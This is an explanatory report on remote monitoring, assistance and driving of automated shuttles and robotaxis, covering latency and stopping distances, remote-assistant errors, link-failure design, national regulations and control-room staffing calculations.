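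Both results are much better than those of a 2023 trial with a Toyota Prius on a British 4G network. *Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving* reports that video took 563 to 648 ms to arrive, depending on resolution, although commands took only 32 ms. The cameras and software differed too, so the improvement is weak evidence of 5G's effect.

Moving vehicles also pass through areas with poor reception. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) compared the same video sent over 5G and over a short-range radio link to roadside units, from a vehicle averaging 30 km/h in Modena, Italy. The radio link was faster for 96.7% of the packets compared, but it dropped out where there were no roadside units. The 5G link was more consistent.

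People can adapt to a steady delay by starting each turn slightly early, but they cannot do this if the delay keeps changing. According to a 2024 review, *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, latency that is both long and variable makes effective operation nearly impossible. Average latency is therefore a poor guide to whether a route is suitable. The operating company needs to know how long the worst delays are and where on the route they happen.

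### What 0.3 seconds does to a stop

In the earlier example, a shuttle at 20 km/h was 10 m from an obstacle when it became visible, and an operator who responded in 1.2 s reduced the impact speed to 12 km/h. If the same operator sits in a control room and the connection adds 0.3 s of latency, the shuttle travels another 1.7 m before it brakes and hits the obstacle at 16 km/h, with nearly twice as much kinetic energy.

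The next table repeats the example for other latencies, with the same 1.2 s response and braking at 3 m/s². The last column gives the highest speed from which the shuttle could stop within the 10 m.

| Latency | Impact speed from 20 km/h | Highest speed that avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None (on board) | 12 km/h | 17.8 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 15 km/h | 16.6 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 16 km/h | 16.0 km/h |
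| 0.5 s | 19 km/h | 15.0 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 20 km/h | 12.9 km/h |

At a fixed speed, a few tenths of a second of latency make a collision much worse. But a shuttle can make up for half a second of latency by slowing down by less than 3 km/h. On most shuttle routes that would add a minute or two to each run, so latency alone is not a strong reason to keep a person on board.

The delay also distorts what the operator sees. If a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h meets an oncoming car at 50 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 19.4 m every second, so an image that is 0.2 s old shows the car almost 4 m further away than it is. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 7856, 2025), the international standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles, calls this the "distance error due to latency". It is a more useful measure than a limit in milliseconds because it accounts for the speed of the surrounding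 traffic.

Fixed delay limits can still work for one vehicle in one place. *Transmission line latency*, a requirement from the European research project VALU3S, allows 200 ms for video and 50 ms for commands for a tow truck with a top speed of 5 km/h. At that speed, the truck moves about 35 cm in the combined 250 ms. The Luxembourg car's video would have met the 200 ms limit on average, but not every time.

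### What the screen leaves out

Even when delay is low, video may show a remote operator too little detail. If a camera covers 110 degrees and sends a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a child 30 cm wide and 20 m away would take up about seven pixels across, and compression can blur those. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, put the typical bandwidth available on 4G at 3 to 8 Mbit/s, which forces heavy compression. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which people reacted more slowly when image quality was poor.

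Depth is also harder to judge remotely. When a person on board leans sideways, nearby objects shift against the background, which helps them judge distance. Leaning doesn't change the view on a screen, so a remote operator has to rely on the size of objects and the movement of the vehicle, or on size alone when the shuttle is stopped at a junction.

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) suggests testing remote drivers on things a driver normally feels, such as the slope of the road and the vehicle's speed. For a safety operator, the most important missing sensation is probably deceleration. Someone on board can feel whether the shuttle has begun to brake for a pedestrian. A remote operator has to work this out from the picture or a speed display, so the 1.2 s in the example may be too optimistic even before adding latency.

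Some of these losses have technical remedies. Microphones can pick up a siren or a shout. In the Luxembourg control station, the seat moved with simulated acceleration and braking, and the steering wheel pushed back against the driver's hands. Eye contact is harder to replace, because a pedestrian at the kerb cannot tell where the remote operator is looking, or whether there is one.

### Delay in the driving experiments

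Experiments on remote driving mostly agree that short delays do little harm and long ones do a lot, but they disagree on at what delay the harm begins. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove a simulated city route with pedestrians, traffic lights, overtaking and a turn across traffic. Raising the delay from 50 to 150 ms did not significantly change driving times, workload or the intensity of braking and steering.

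The students had no crashes at 50 ms and three at 150 ms, too few to rule out chance. They had three more at 150 ms with a predictive display, which marks where the vehicle should be by now. Musicant and colleagues concluded that such a display can help little when the delay is this short. They also describe an older simulator study with a 500 ms delay, in which drivers went 30% slower and strayed about two and a half times as far from their path. In that study, a predictive display recovered much of the lost performance.

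Between those extremes, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people steering a small mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. In a 2019 study that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues review, drivers did well at 150 ms and clearly worse at 300 ms on a slalom-like task, though they could still manage many simple low-speed tasks.

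A company that compares these thresholds with its network latency alone would underestimate the risk. Musicant and colleagues chose 150 ms because it is typical of mobile networks, but the total delay in the Luxembourg car was about 500 ms, mostly from the camera and the steering. Performance in the experiments declined at much shorter delays.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delays closer to that level. Their 25 participants drove a simulated car past hazards such as roadworks, a faulty railway crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus. The simulator already had a delay of 413 ms, and the researchers added another 100 or 300 ms. With the longer delay, drivers made more steering corrections. Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so it is unclear whether the extra delay caused more crashes.

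The researchers also concluded that heart signals reveal overload before driving gets worse. This is hard to accept because their results table shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising with latency, when one should fall as the other rises.

These findings apply mainly to people who steer. Steering is continuous, and each late correction can require another, while a stop command is delayed only once. A connection too slow for remote driving may therefore still be good enough for a person whose only duty is to stop the shuttle.

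### Joining a scene halfway through

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for knowing what is around, what it is doing and what may happen next. An operator who has been watching a shuttle for ten minutes knows that a cyclist is about to emerge from behind the bus, while someone who has just opened the camera feed does not.

Research on drivers gives a rough idea of how long situation awareness takes to build. Drivers who have been looking away from the road need about 7 s to regain it, according to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020). A shuttle at 20 km/h covers 39 m in that time. A remote operator may well need longer, since the doctoral thesis by Mutzenich (2022) suggests that remote operators will have less situation awareness than a person in the vehicle.

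Remote operators should therefore intervene only when the vehicle has stopped, unless they have been watching the scene all along. The ISO standard requires remote driving to begin and end at a standstill.

Better displays can help once the operator is looking. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to assist a simulated shuttle at a city junction where the traffic-light signal had failed. The shuttle had stopped and needed to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic. The participants watched for a gap and pressed a button to approve the turn. Each did this 24 times, across three camera views, with and without fog, and with and without boxes highlighting other road users.

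Fog increased the number of collisions, and the boxes reduced it. With the boxes, people performed about as well in fog as in clear weather, although they took longer to decide. The camera view did not significantly affect collisions, but people decided faster with a view from directly overhead than from above and behind the shuttle.

The fog in the experiment limited visibility to 25 m, and cars approached at 40 km/h. Without the boxes, a car would have appeared only about 2.3 s before it reached the shuttle. No camera view could make a turn safe under those conditions, so the right answer was to wait or refuse. A remote assistant who feels responsible for getting the shuttle moving may find that hard, particularly with passengers waiting.

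The boxes come from the vehicle's own sensors, so if the sensors miss a pedestrian on a real road, she gets no box. An assistant who has learned to look for boxes may then overlook her too.

### One operator, one shuttle and a stop command

For an operator who continuously watches one shuttle, however, a missing box can be an early warning. If the screen shows a pedestrian in the road without a box around her, the operator can see at once that the software may not have detected her, and can press stop before the shuttle fails to brake. This could save more time than is lost to latency. An attendant on board could get the same information from a tablet, but only by looking away from the road.

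Nobody seems to have tested this on shuttle operators, and it would not catch every failure. In Punggol, for example, the software had detected the girl, so drawing the shuttle's planned path over the video would have been more useful.

Apart from the screen and the delay, this kind of remote supervision is much the same as supervising on board with only an emergency stop. It has the same limits, and the operator's vigilance declines in the same way. One advantage is that a rear camera can show the traffic behind on the same screen, so the operator can more easily avoid a hard stop in front of a tram.

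### Wrong answers from remote assistants

Remote assistants cannot catch an error that the vehicle has not noticed. In one collision, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked by itself but still hit a student on foot, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant, in Michigan, became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

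When the vehicle does ask for help, the answer may be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the clearest official account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

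The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles drove past the bus before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus too, followed by the car behind it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have had a poor image, looked at the wrong moment, or taken the passing cars as a sign the road was open.

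Like the e-Palette in Tokyo, the car stopped correctly and then moved again because of a human judgement. It had been safer before it requested help. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this one accepted it.

A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car for a minute, while a wrong "No" sent it past children who might have been crossing. When one wrong answer is much more dangerous than the other, the software could require a second assistant to agree before the car moves, or keep the car stopped while its own cameras still detect flashing lights. Waymo had already announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of similar incidents, but that update did not prevent this one.

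Some shuttles would depend even more on their remote assistants. In one scenario in the ISO standard, a shuttle wants to leave a bus bay, but its sensors do not reach far enough behind it. An assistant checks extra cameras on the vehicle or the roadside and advises whether it is safe to go. In another, the assistant looks for crossing traffic that the shuttle cannot detect. The assistant is then replacing the sensors rather than double-checking them, so the shuttle may act directly on the assistant's mistake.

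The standard leaves out left turns across oncoming traffic because they are too varied and would put a high workload on the assistant. Schrank and colleagues tested this manoeuvre, and their participants had collisions even in a simulator with a clear task and one vehicle to look after, which supports leaving it out.

### Collisions under remote driving

Remote drivers can move a vehicle that has become stuck, but they can also crash it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three such collisions in the reports that Tesla filed with the US vehicle safety regulator:

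- In July 2025, a car would not move forward and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h).
- In January 2026, a remote operator took over after a request for help with navigation and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h).
- In May 2026, a remote operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph (3 km/h).

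The Houston car had only minor damage, and nobody was hurt. Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate or judge whether three collisions is a poor record.

The reports also do not give the latency. The hidden stump suggests a problem with the view, and the collision with the fence could have resulted from a steering error, delayed video or confusion about which way the wheels were pointing. Low speed did not prevent these collisions, though it probably kept the damage small. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that Tesla told US lawmakers that remote operators may drive only below 10 mph (16 km/h). It also reports that a safety monitor was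 behind the wheel in both of the earlier collisions, which happened in Austin. In each case, two people were therefore in a position to stop the car, and neither did so in time. Each may have thought the other was in charge.

Tesla's account of the Houston collision calls the person a "remote assistance operator", although that person was evidently controlling the car. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) proposes distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by how the human and the vehicle interact, rather than by the operator's equipment. Under this proposal, choosing between two paths on a touchscreen is assistance, while following a suggested path by hand is driving. Regulators need that distinction to count collisions under remote driving properly.

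Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stuck car at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but the company says only trainees have used it.

The ISO standard allows more than Waymo's tool and less than Tesla's policy. It permits remote driving only as a last resort, when remote assistance has not solved the problem, and limits it to 6 km/h for 60 s at a time, so the vehicle can travel at most 100 m. With a response time of 1.2 s and a latency of 0.5 s, a remote driver can stop a shuttle in 3.3 m from 6 km/h, but needs 10.9 m from the 10 mph that Tesla allows.

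At 6 km/h, a remote driver could still deal with some emergencies. In the eleven seconds before the Las Vegas collision, a half-second delay would have mattered little to a remote operator who was already watching and could sound the horn or reverse. An operator who first had to answer a call would have used most of that time understanding the scene.

### When the connection fails

A shuttle has to detect a lost connection from the absence of messages, because a failed link cannot deliver a warning. The control station sends a short signal at regular intervals, perhaps ten times a second, and the shuttle restarts a timer when each one arrives. If the timer runs out before the next signal arrives, the shuttle treats the link as lost.

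A shuttle that loses its connection brakes when a timer runs out, and the length of that timer is a compromise. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.8 m before it reacts if the timer is set to 0.5 s, and 11.1 m if it is set to 2 s. But if the timer is very short, every brief gap in reception brings the shuttle to a halt, and passengers may fall. A lost connection doesn't mean there is anything in the way, so the shuttle can usually brake gently, at 1.5 m/s² or less, while its own obstacle detection remains ready to brake harder.

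The video can also fail while the signals keep arriving. A frozen picture of an empty street looks just like a live one when the shuttle is standing still. The control station should therefore display the age of the picture and blank the screen when the picture is too old. It should also report that age to the shuttle, which otherwise cannot detect that its operator is seeing an old picture. Measuring the age requires accurate clocks at both ends, and the ISO standard specifies that they agree to within 0.05 s.

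What the shuttle should do next depends on the role of the person it has lost:

| Role of the remote operator | After the link fails | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with a stop command | The software still drives, but nobody can catch its errors | Slow down, then stop somewhere safe |
| Remote assistance | The software still drives, but gets no answers | Continue if it needs no help, otherwise wait |
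| Remote driving | Nobody is driving | Stop at once |

For remote driving, the ISO standard requires the on-board equipment to check the connection continuously and to bring the vehicle to a standstill or another minimal risk condition if the connection is no longer good enough. A remotely monitored shuttle could slow down before the link fails completely. Based on the table of stopping speeds, it could slow to 15 km/h when latency reaches 0.5 s and to 12 km/h when latency reaches 1 s.

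An ordinary remote stop button sends a message over the network, so it does nothing if the network is down. A safer design lets the shuttle drive only while it keeps receiving permission. Pressing the button ends the permission, as does a broken link. The operator can therefore stop the shuttle even if no message gets through, but only after the shuttle's timer for receiving permission runs out.

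Even so, the network should not be the only way to stop the shuttle. An onboard software fault could make the shuttle ignore the loss of permission, and an operator may not see the danger. The shuttle needs automatic braking that works without a connection, and a wired emergency stop that passengers or staff can reach. The permission signal also needs protection against intruders, since anyone who could imitate it could keep a shuttle moving after its operator had pressed stop.

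A second network link reduces the time a shuttle is disconnected, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. If each link is down 1% of the time, a shuttle with one link is disconnected for nearly five minutes in an eight-hour day. With two independent links, that falls to about three seconds. But real links share weak points. In Modena, the 5G and roadside radio links both ended in the same city network, so a fault there would have cut off both. Two mobile operators may use the same mast, and a power cut in the control room disconnects every shuttle at once.

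An operating company can measure most of this before service begins by driving the route at different times of day, including when a football match or concert overloads the mobile network, and marking where the video is late or missing. If that happens at a level crossing or busy junction, the shuttle should check its connection before entering, because stopping in the middle could be worse than losing the connection.

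### What a control room does better

A remote operator has advantages over an attendant in the cabin. The operator can see in several directions at once, including behind the shuttle and along its sides, where a standing passenger might block an attendant's view. Roadside cameras can also show the operator what is around a corner.

The remote operator also doesn't have to stand in a moving vehicle for hours, keep their balance or answer passengers while watching the road, and hard braking cannot throw them to the floor. But they have less to lose in a collision. Musicant and colleagues mention the concern that remote drivers may feel less responsible for what happens, though it is hard to say how much that affects people who know their employer is recording them.

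Remote operators are much easier to relieve than on-board attendants. If attention declines within half an hour, a control room can change operators every 20 minutes, while a shuttle can change its attendant only where a replacement is waiting. The incoming operator should watch alongside the outgoing one for at least about ten seconds before taking over, and the two should agree aloud on when control passes.

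Two British guides apply to running such a control room, and they fill the gap left by the British standards for operators who are on board or in sight. BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1886) deals with the equipment and the information that operators need. It covers three classes of remote operation: monitoring, assistance and driving. Its companion, BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887), deals with the people. The human factors guide covers only development testing and advanced trials, so a company that runs a permanent service would have to justify for itself why the same practices are enough.

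The biggest advantage of remote supervision may be that it is easier to audit. A control room can record the images the operator saw, how delayed they were, and when the operator pressed each control. After a collision with a pedestrian, investigators can replay the images to establish whether the pedestrian was visible on the screen. With an on-board attendant, investigators have to reconstruct what the attendant could see from where they were standing.

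The same equipment makes it easier to test operators with simulated events. Software could add a pedestrian to the video and measure how long the operator takes to respond. This is risky on a live feed, because the false pedestrian might hide a real one or cause a needless stop. It would be safer to show the operator a recording of the same route during a shift, without revealing that it isn't live, while another operator supervises the shuttle.

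## When no one need be on board: law, staffing and passenger emergencies

A remote operator who watches one shuttle costs about as much as an attendant who rides in it. Remote supervision saves money when one person covers several vehicles, but then nobody is watching most of them at any given moment. Such a service is safe only if the vehicle itself handles every danger that develops within seconds, so that the remote operator only has to deal with problems that can wait.

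### What can wait

A remote assistant may take seconds or minutes to answer a call. They then need perhaps 7 s to understand the scene, if research on drivers is a guide, and a little longer to decide what to do. Even a total of ten seconds would be quick, and a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 56 m in that time. The shuttle must therefore handle pedestrians, red lights and faults in its own steering without help, and the assistant can deal only with problems that can wait, such as a badly parked van.

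In Las Vegas, the truck took 11 s to reach the stationary shuttle, which is too little time for a remote assistant to step in if they have to answer a call first. With nobody aboard, the shuttle would have to sound its own horn and, if its rear sensors showed a clear road, back away. A fire or a heart attack leaves more time, but it requires physical help as well as decisions.

Removing the safety operator also means that nobody catches the vehicle's errors. If an operator misses one dangerous error in seven, as drivers did in one of the simulator studies, removing the operator multiplies the uncaught errors by seven. To keep the service as safe as it was, the vehicle would have to make one-seventh as many dangerous errors. If the operator missed half of the errors, the vehicle would only have to make half as many.

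Such an improvement is hard to prove by driving. By a common statistical rule, if a vehicle covers a given distance without an injury, we can be 95% confident that its injury rate is below about three per that distance. Showing a rate below one injury per million kilometres therefore requires about three million kilometres without an injury. One bus averaging 15 km/h for ten hours a day covers about 55,000 km a year, so it would need about 55 years. Most of the evidence for removing the operator therefore has to come from simulation, closed-track tests and close study of minor errors.

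### Two British tests

Under Britain's trialling code, organisers using remote control must assure themselves that their system can "deliver the same level of safety as having a driver inside of the vehicle", a test that predates driverless services. They also need real-time supervision of the vehicle and its surroundings, and backups for failures. The quotation is from the Department for Transport's November 2023 version, and the June 2026 revision may have changed the wording.

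A remote operator can pass this test for braking if the shuttle travels more slowly. In the earlier table of stopping speeds, half a second of latency reduced the speed by less than 3 km/h. But a lower speed does not help a passenger who has collapsed, and the code does not specify which of a driver's jobs count as safety. The organisers also make the comparison themselves.

A service in which one assistant answers calls from 20 shuttles fails the test because nobody supervises each shuttle in real time. It could still be safer than a service with a bored attendant on each shuttle. The code compares on-board with remote supervision, so it is a poor measure of a vehicle that is supposed to need no supervisor.

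The pilot scheme of March 2026 therefore uses a different comparison. With nobody controlling or monitoring it, the automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport expects a company that uses remote assistance to document its latency, bandwidth and network coverage, to have a fallback in case the connection fails, and to demonstrate the arrangement in practice.

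This rules out a halfway arrangement. A shuttle that drives well everywhere except at one junction, where a remote person has to be ready to brake, still needs a safety driver in the legal sense and falls under the trialling code. The company has to fix the problem at the junction, route the shuttle around the junction or keep the operator.

The department thinks vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls, such as purpose-built shuttles, are unlikely to be approved under the current routes because the rules do not yet allow for such designs. So the first British services will probably use adapted cars and minibuses.

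The British government opened permit applications on 22 May 2026 and said the first rides could follow later in the year (*Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). A passenger service also needs the consent of the local licensing or bus-franchising body. According to *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, the first permits will last 12 to 18 months. Permits could last up to five years once the full legislation is in force, which the government expects from late 2027.

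### The remote person in other countries' laws

Germany has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the road. When the vehicle cannot continue, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition. It must do the same if the supervisor orders something that would endanger people, and must not carry out the order. This last rule might have stopped the Waymo in Austin from acting on a wrong answer about the school bus, but only if its software had detected the danger.

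A separate German ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. It covers a person who steers the vehicle in real time, and the law treats that person as the driver.

Under Japan's April 2023 rules for "specified automated operation", the company must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or sits at remote monitoring equipment. The supervisor is not expected to brake for pedestrians. A remote supervisor must check that the equipment is working and end the automated operation if it is not. After a collision, the supervisor must make sure that someone calls the emergency services and that staff go to the scene.

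Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving took effect on 1 March 2025. Driverless vehicles there may use only routes the authorities have approved, and an operator in a control centre monitors the vehicles.

California places more emphasis on the police and fire services. Its permit rules require a link that gives remote staff the vehicle's location and status and lets them talk to passengers. From July 2026, state law also requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line open and fit each vehicle with a voice link for responders. If officials ask a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, the company must direct them away within two minutes.

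| Rules | Must the person watch continuously? | What must they be able to do? | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervision | No, but they must be ready to respond | Approve manoeuvres, switch off automated driving, contact passengers | No fixed number |
| Germany, remote driving | Yes | Steer, accelerate and brake | One at a time |
| Japan | They must keep watch over the monitoring system | End the automated operation, get help to the scene | No fixed number |
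| Switzerland | They monitor from a control centre | Step in when the vehicle cannot continue | Apparently no fixed number |
| California | They need the vehicle's status, not a constant view of the road | Talk to passengers and responders, direct vehicles away from an area | Apparently no fixed number |
| Britain, pilot scheme | Not for driving safety | Advise the vehicle, respond to faults and passengers' problems | No fixed number in the operator requirements |

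Apart from German remote driving, none of these rules depends on a remote person to prevent a collision that is seconds away. The lack of a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles is sensible, because the right number of operators depends on how often the vehicles call for help and how long each call lasts. But without a fixed ratio, the regulator has to examine the company's staffing calculation, which is easy to get wrong.

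### Eiheiji and Tampere

Japan's first service under the 2023 rules began that May in Eiheiji, Fukui Prefecture. Small electric carts follow a guide cable along 2 km of former railway at up to 12 km/h. The path is closed to ordinary cars but open to pedestrians and cyclists. One remote supervisor covers up to three carts.

On 29 October 2023, a cart carrying passengers touched an unattended bicycle at the side of the path. Nobody was hurt. Investigators traced the collision to the image recognition software, which had been trained on too few pictures of bicycles in that position. The service stopped, then resumed in March 2024 after engineers improved the software.

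This was an unannounced failure, so nothing triggered a call to the supervisor. Software that responds in 0.3 s can stop a cart from 12 km/h in about 2.9 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². A remote supervisor who is already watching the cart, with a response time of 1.2 s and a latency of 0.5 s, needs 7.5 m. A supervisor who is watching another cart will not stop this one. Low speed kept the consequences small, but the same error with a child sitting on the path would have been far more serious.

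Tampere, in Finland, has a similar low-speed service on ordinary streets. Line 301 connects a residential area to a tram stop, and each bus carries up to 12 passengers. The buses began running in November 2025 with safety drivers, who left on 24 June 2026. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026), a Finnish news report, confirmed the start of service without them that day.

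Professionals monitor the buses in real time and can intervene, according to *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026), the city's own account. Passengers have an emergency call system, and the monitoring centre receives continuous sound and video from the cabin. Everybody must stay seated and wear a seat belt because the bus stops very quickly if it detects an obstacle. No staff are aboard to check the belts, so the company depends on passengers to wear them and on whoever is watching the video.

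### Stavanger

The bus in Stavanger, Norway, is larger and faster. It is 8.3 m long and can carry up to 52 people. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) gives its top speed as 40 km/h and describes a route with an 800 m tunnel. The bus is a Karsan e-ATAK, the same model as the bus that the tram hit in Gothenburg, and has carried passengers with a safety driver aboard since June 2022.

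The Norwegian Public Roads Administration (Statens vegvesen) approved operation without a safety driver in April 2026, although several newspapers reported the approval as new in July. According to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*, the approval covers selected sections of the line. Wilkins, citing the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports in *Norway Approves Autonomous Buses for Public Roads* that approval also depended on the bus passing a conditional pilot. The administration grants test permits only for a limited period and requires traffic to be at least as safe as it would be without the automated vehicle.

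When the bus has no safety driver, the control centre monitors it through cameras over a 5G network and helps when the bus requests it. The bus also needs permission to change lanes or overtake, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). At 40 km/h the bus travels 111 m in ten seconds, so an operator's judgement that a gap is clear would be out of date before the bus could act on it. The permission therefore makes sense only as approval for a particular manoeuvre, with the bus checking for traffic and choosing when to start.

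Norway's driverless bus will still have someone aboard besides the passengers. Staunstrup (2026), in *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss*, describes a host who helps passengers but does not drive, and Teknisk Ukeblad also mentions a helper. IAA Transportation reports that the permit no longer requires an attendant. These accounts are compatible if Vy and Kolumbus, which run the service, have chosen to provide a host even though the permit does not require one.

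It is unclear whether the driverless service has begun. Wilkins expected buses to start in May. Karsan aimed for the third quarter of the year, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*, and Teknisk Ukeblad reported on 22 July that the service would start later that month, on a longer route. None of these sources describes a driverless run with passengers, and no public confirmation appears to have followed. Tampere had already been running without safety drivers for four weeks when both July reports called the Stavanger bus Europe's first.

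The Swedish agency revoked its permit after the Gothenburg collision, but the Norwegian authority held that the collision did not change the risk in Stavanger, according to Staunstrup. Differences between the streets may justify the different decisions, since Stavanger has no trams. But a lorry can also follow a bus too closely, and without a safety driver, no one can be relied on to take over before the bus brakes too hard, as staff at the control centre would only see the collision happen.

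### How many people the control room needs

Applied Autonomy, which supplies the control-room software in Stavanger, promotes it as a way for one operator to oversee several vehicles. Overseeing could mean watching the buses or answering their calls. If an operator looks at six buses in turn for 5 s each, each bus goes unwatched for 25 s at a time, long enough to travel nearly 280 m at 40 km/h. That person is not a safety operator for any of the six, but can answer calls from all of them. The main concern is then how long the buses have to wait for an answer.

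Suppose 20 shuttles each call an operator once an hour on average, at random and independently, and each call takes two minutes on average. One operator could handle these calls in about 40 minutes of each hour, but two-thirds of callers would have to wait because the operator would already be on another call.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Erlang's work on telephone exchanges made possible, gives the chance of waiting with more operators. Let a be the average number of calls in progress if nobody has to wait, here 20 × 2/60 = 0.67, and c the number of operators. First calculate

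B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The chance of waiting is then B divided by the sum of B and the terms 1, a, a²/2!, …, aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!. For two operators, B is 0.222 × 1.5 = 0.333, and the chance is 0.333/(1 + 0.667 + 0.333), or one in six. The last two columns come from the same model, which assumes some calls are much longer than others.

| Operators on duty | Chance that a call has to wait | Average wait for those calls | Chance of waiting more than a minute |
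|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 6 min | 56% |
| 2 | 17% | 1.5 min | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 51 s | 1% |

(A shuttle that is already waiting cannot call again, so the true figures are slightly lower, mainly for a single operator.)

Employing three operators for 20 shuttles still saves a lot of staff time. If the service runs 14 hours a day, three positions require 294 hours of work a week, or eight to nine people working 35 hours each. Putting an attendant in every shuttle would require 56 people. Both figures leave out holidays, sickness and breaks. Putting a host in every shuttle would cancel most of the saving, though hosts need less training than safety drivers.

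The chance of waiting depends heavily on how long calls last. If they take four minutes instead of two, perhaps because of fog or new staff, it rises from 17% to 53% with two operators, and from 3% to 18% with three. An operating company should therefore plan for days when calls run long. It should also count routine approvals as calls, because a bus that needs permission for every lane change could easily call more than once an hour.

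Larger control rooms need fewer operators per shuttle. For 200 shuttles with the same need for help, 13 operators keep the chance that a shuttle has to wait to about 2%. Each operator then covers about 15 shuttles instead of seven, because a busy spell on one route usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio is possible only if the cars rarely need help or need it very briefly.

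### When every vehicle calls at once

These calculations assume that the calls are independent. If they are, ten or more of the 20 shuttles will call within the same minute about once in half a million years. But a power cut that turns off the traffic lights can cause that many calls at once.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a fire at a substation, left about 130,000 customers without electricity. Waymo cars stood still at dark junctions in several parts of the city. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. The outage caused a surge of these requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

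The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, by Waymo's count, so most of them could evidently handle a failed signal. Requesting confirmation was a sensible precaution when a single signal failed, and the assistants could easily have handled a few such requests, but requests from across the whole fleet overwhelmed them. Waymo responded by supplying the cars with information about large power cuts, so that they could cross more decisively without requesting confirmation.

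The same thing would happen to the 20 shuttles with three operators. If all of them call at once and each call takes exactly two minutes, the last shuttle waits 12 minutes for an answer. In the larger control room, with 200 shuttles and 13 operators, the last one waits half an hour. The wait is longer there because the pooling that saved money on ordinary days leaves fewer operators per vehicle.

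After the operators clear the queue, the shuttles soon reach another dark junction and call again. Suppose each drives for five minutes between calls. Three operators answer 1.5 calls a minute, so each of the 20 shuttles gets an answer once every 13.3 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for more than eight. Answering all 20 shuttles every five minutes would keep eight operators constantly busy. Every stationary shuttle also blocks traffic, which causes more calls.

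During a network fault, by contrast, the control room gets no calls until the connection returns, and then all the shuttles that need help call at once. In the meantime, no remote command can move a shuttle that has stopped in a junction, so it has to find a better place to stop by itself.

Vehicles that stand still for long enough can develop new problems. Several Waymo cars ran out of battery in traffic around San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and crews had to tow them, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026). By then, more remote assistants would not have helped. A control room needs people who can drive out to the vehicles, and it needs to limit how many vehicles it sends into a crowd.

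An operating company can reduce calls by giving its shuttles a safe default, such as treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop or parking before the affected area. One operator can also close a street to the whole fleet with a single command instead of answering 20 questions about it. If the queue still grows, shuttles should finish their trips, let their passengers out and stay parked. The company could test these measures in an exercise by having half its fleet call at once.

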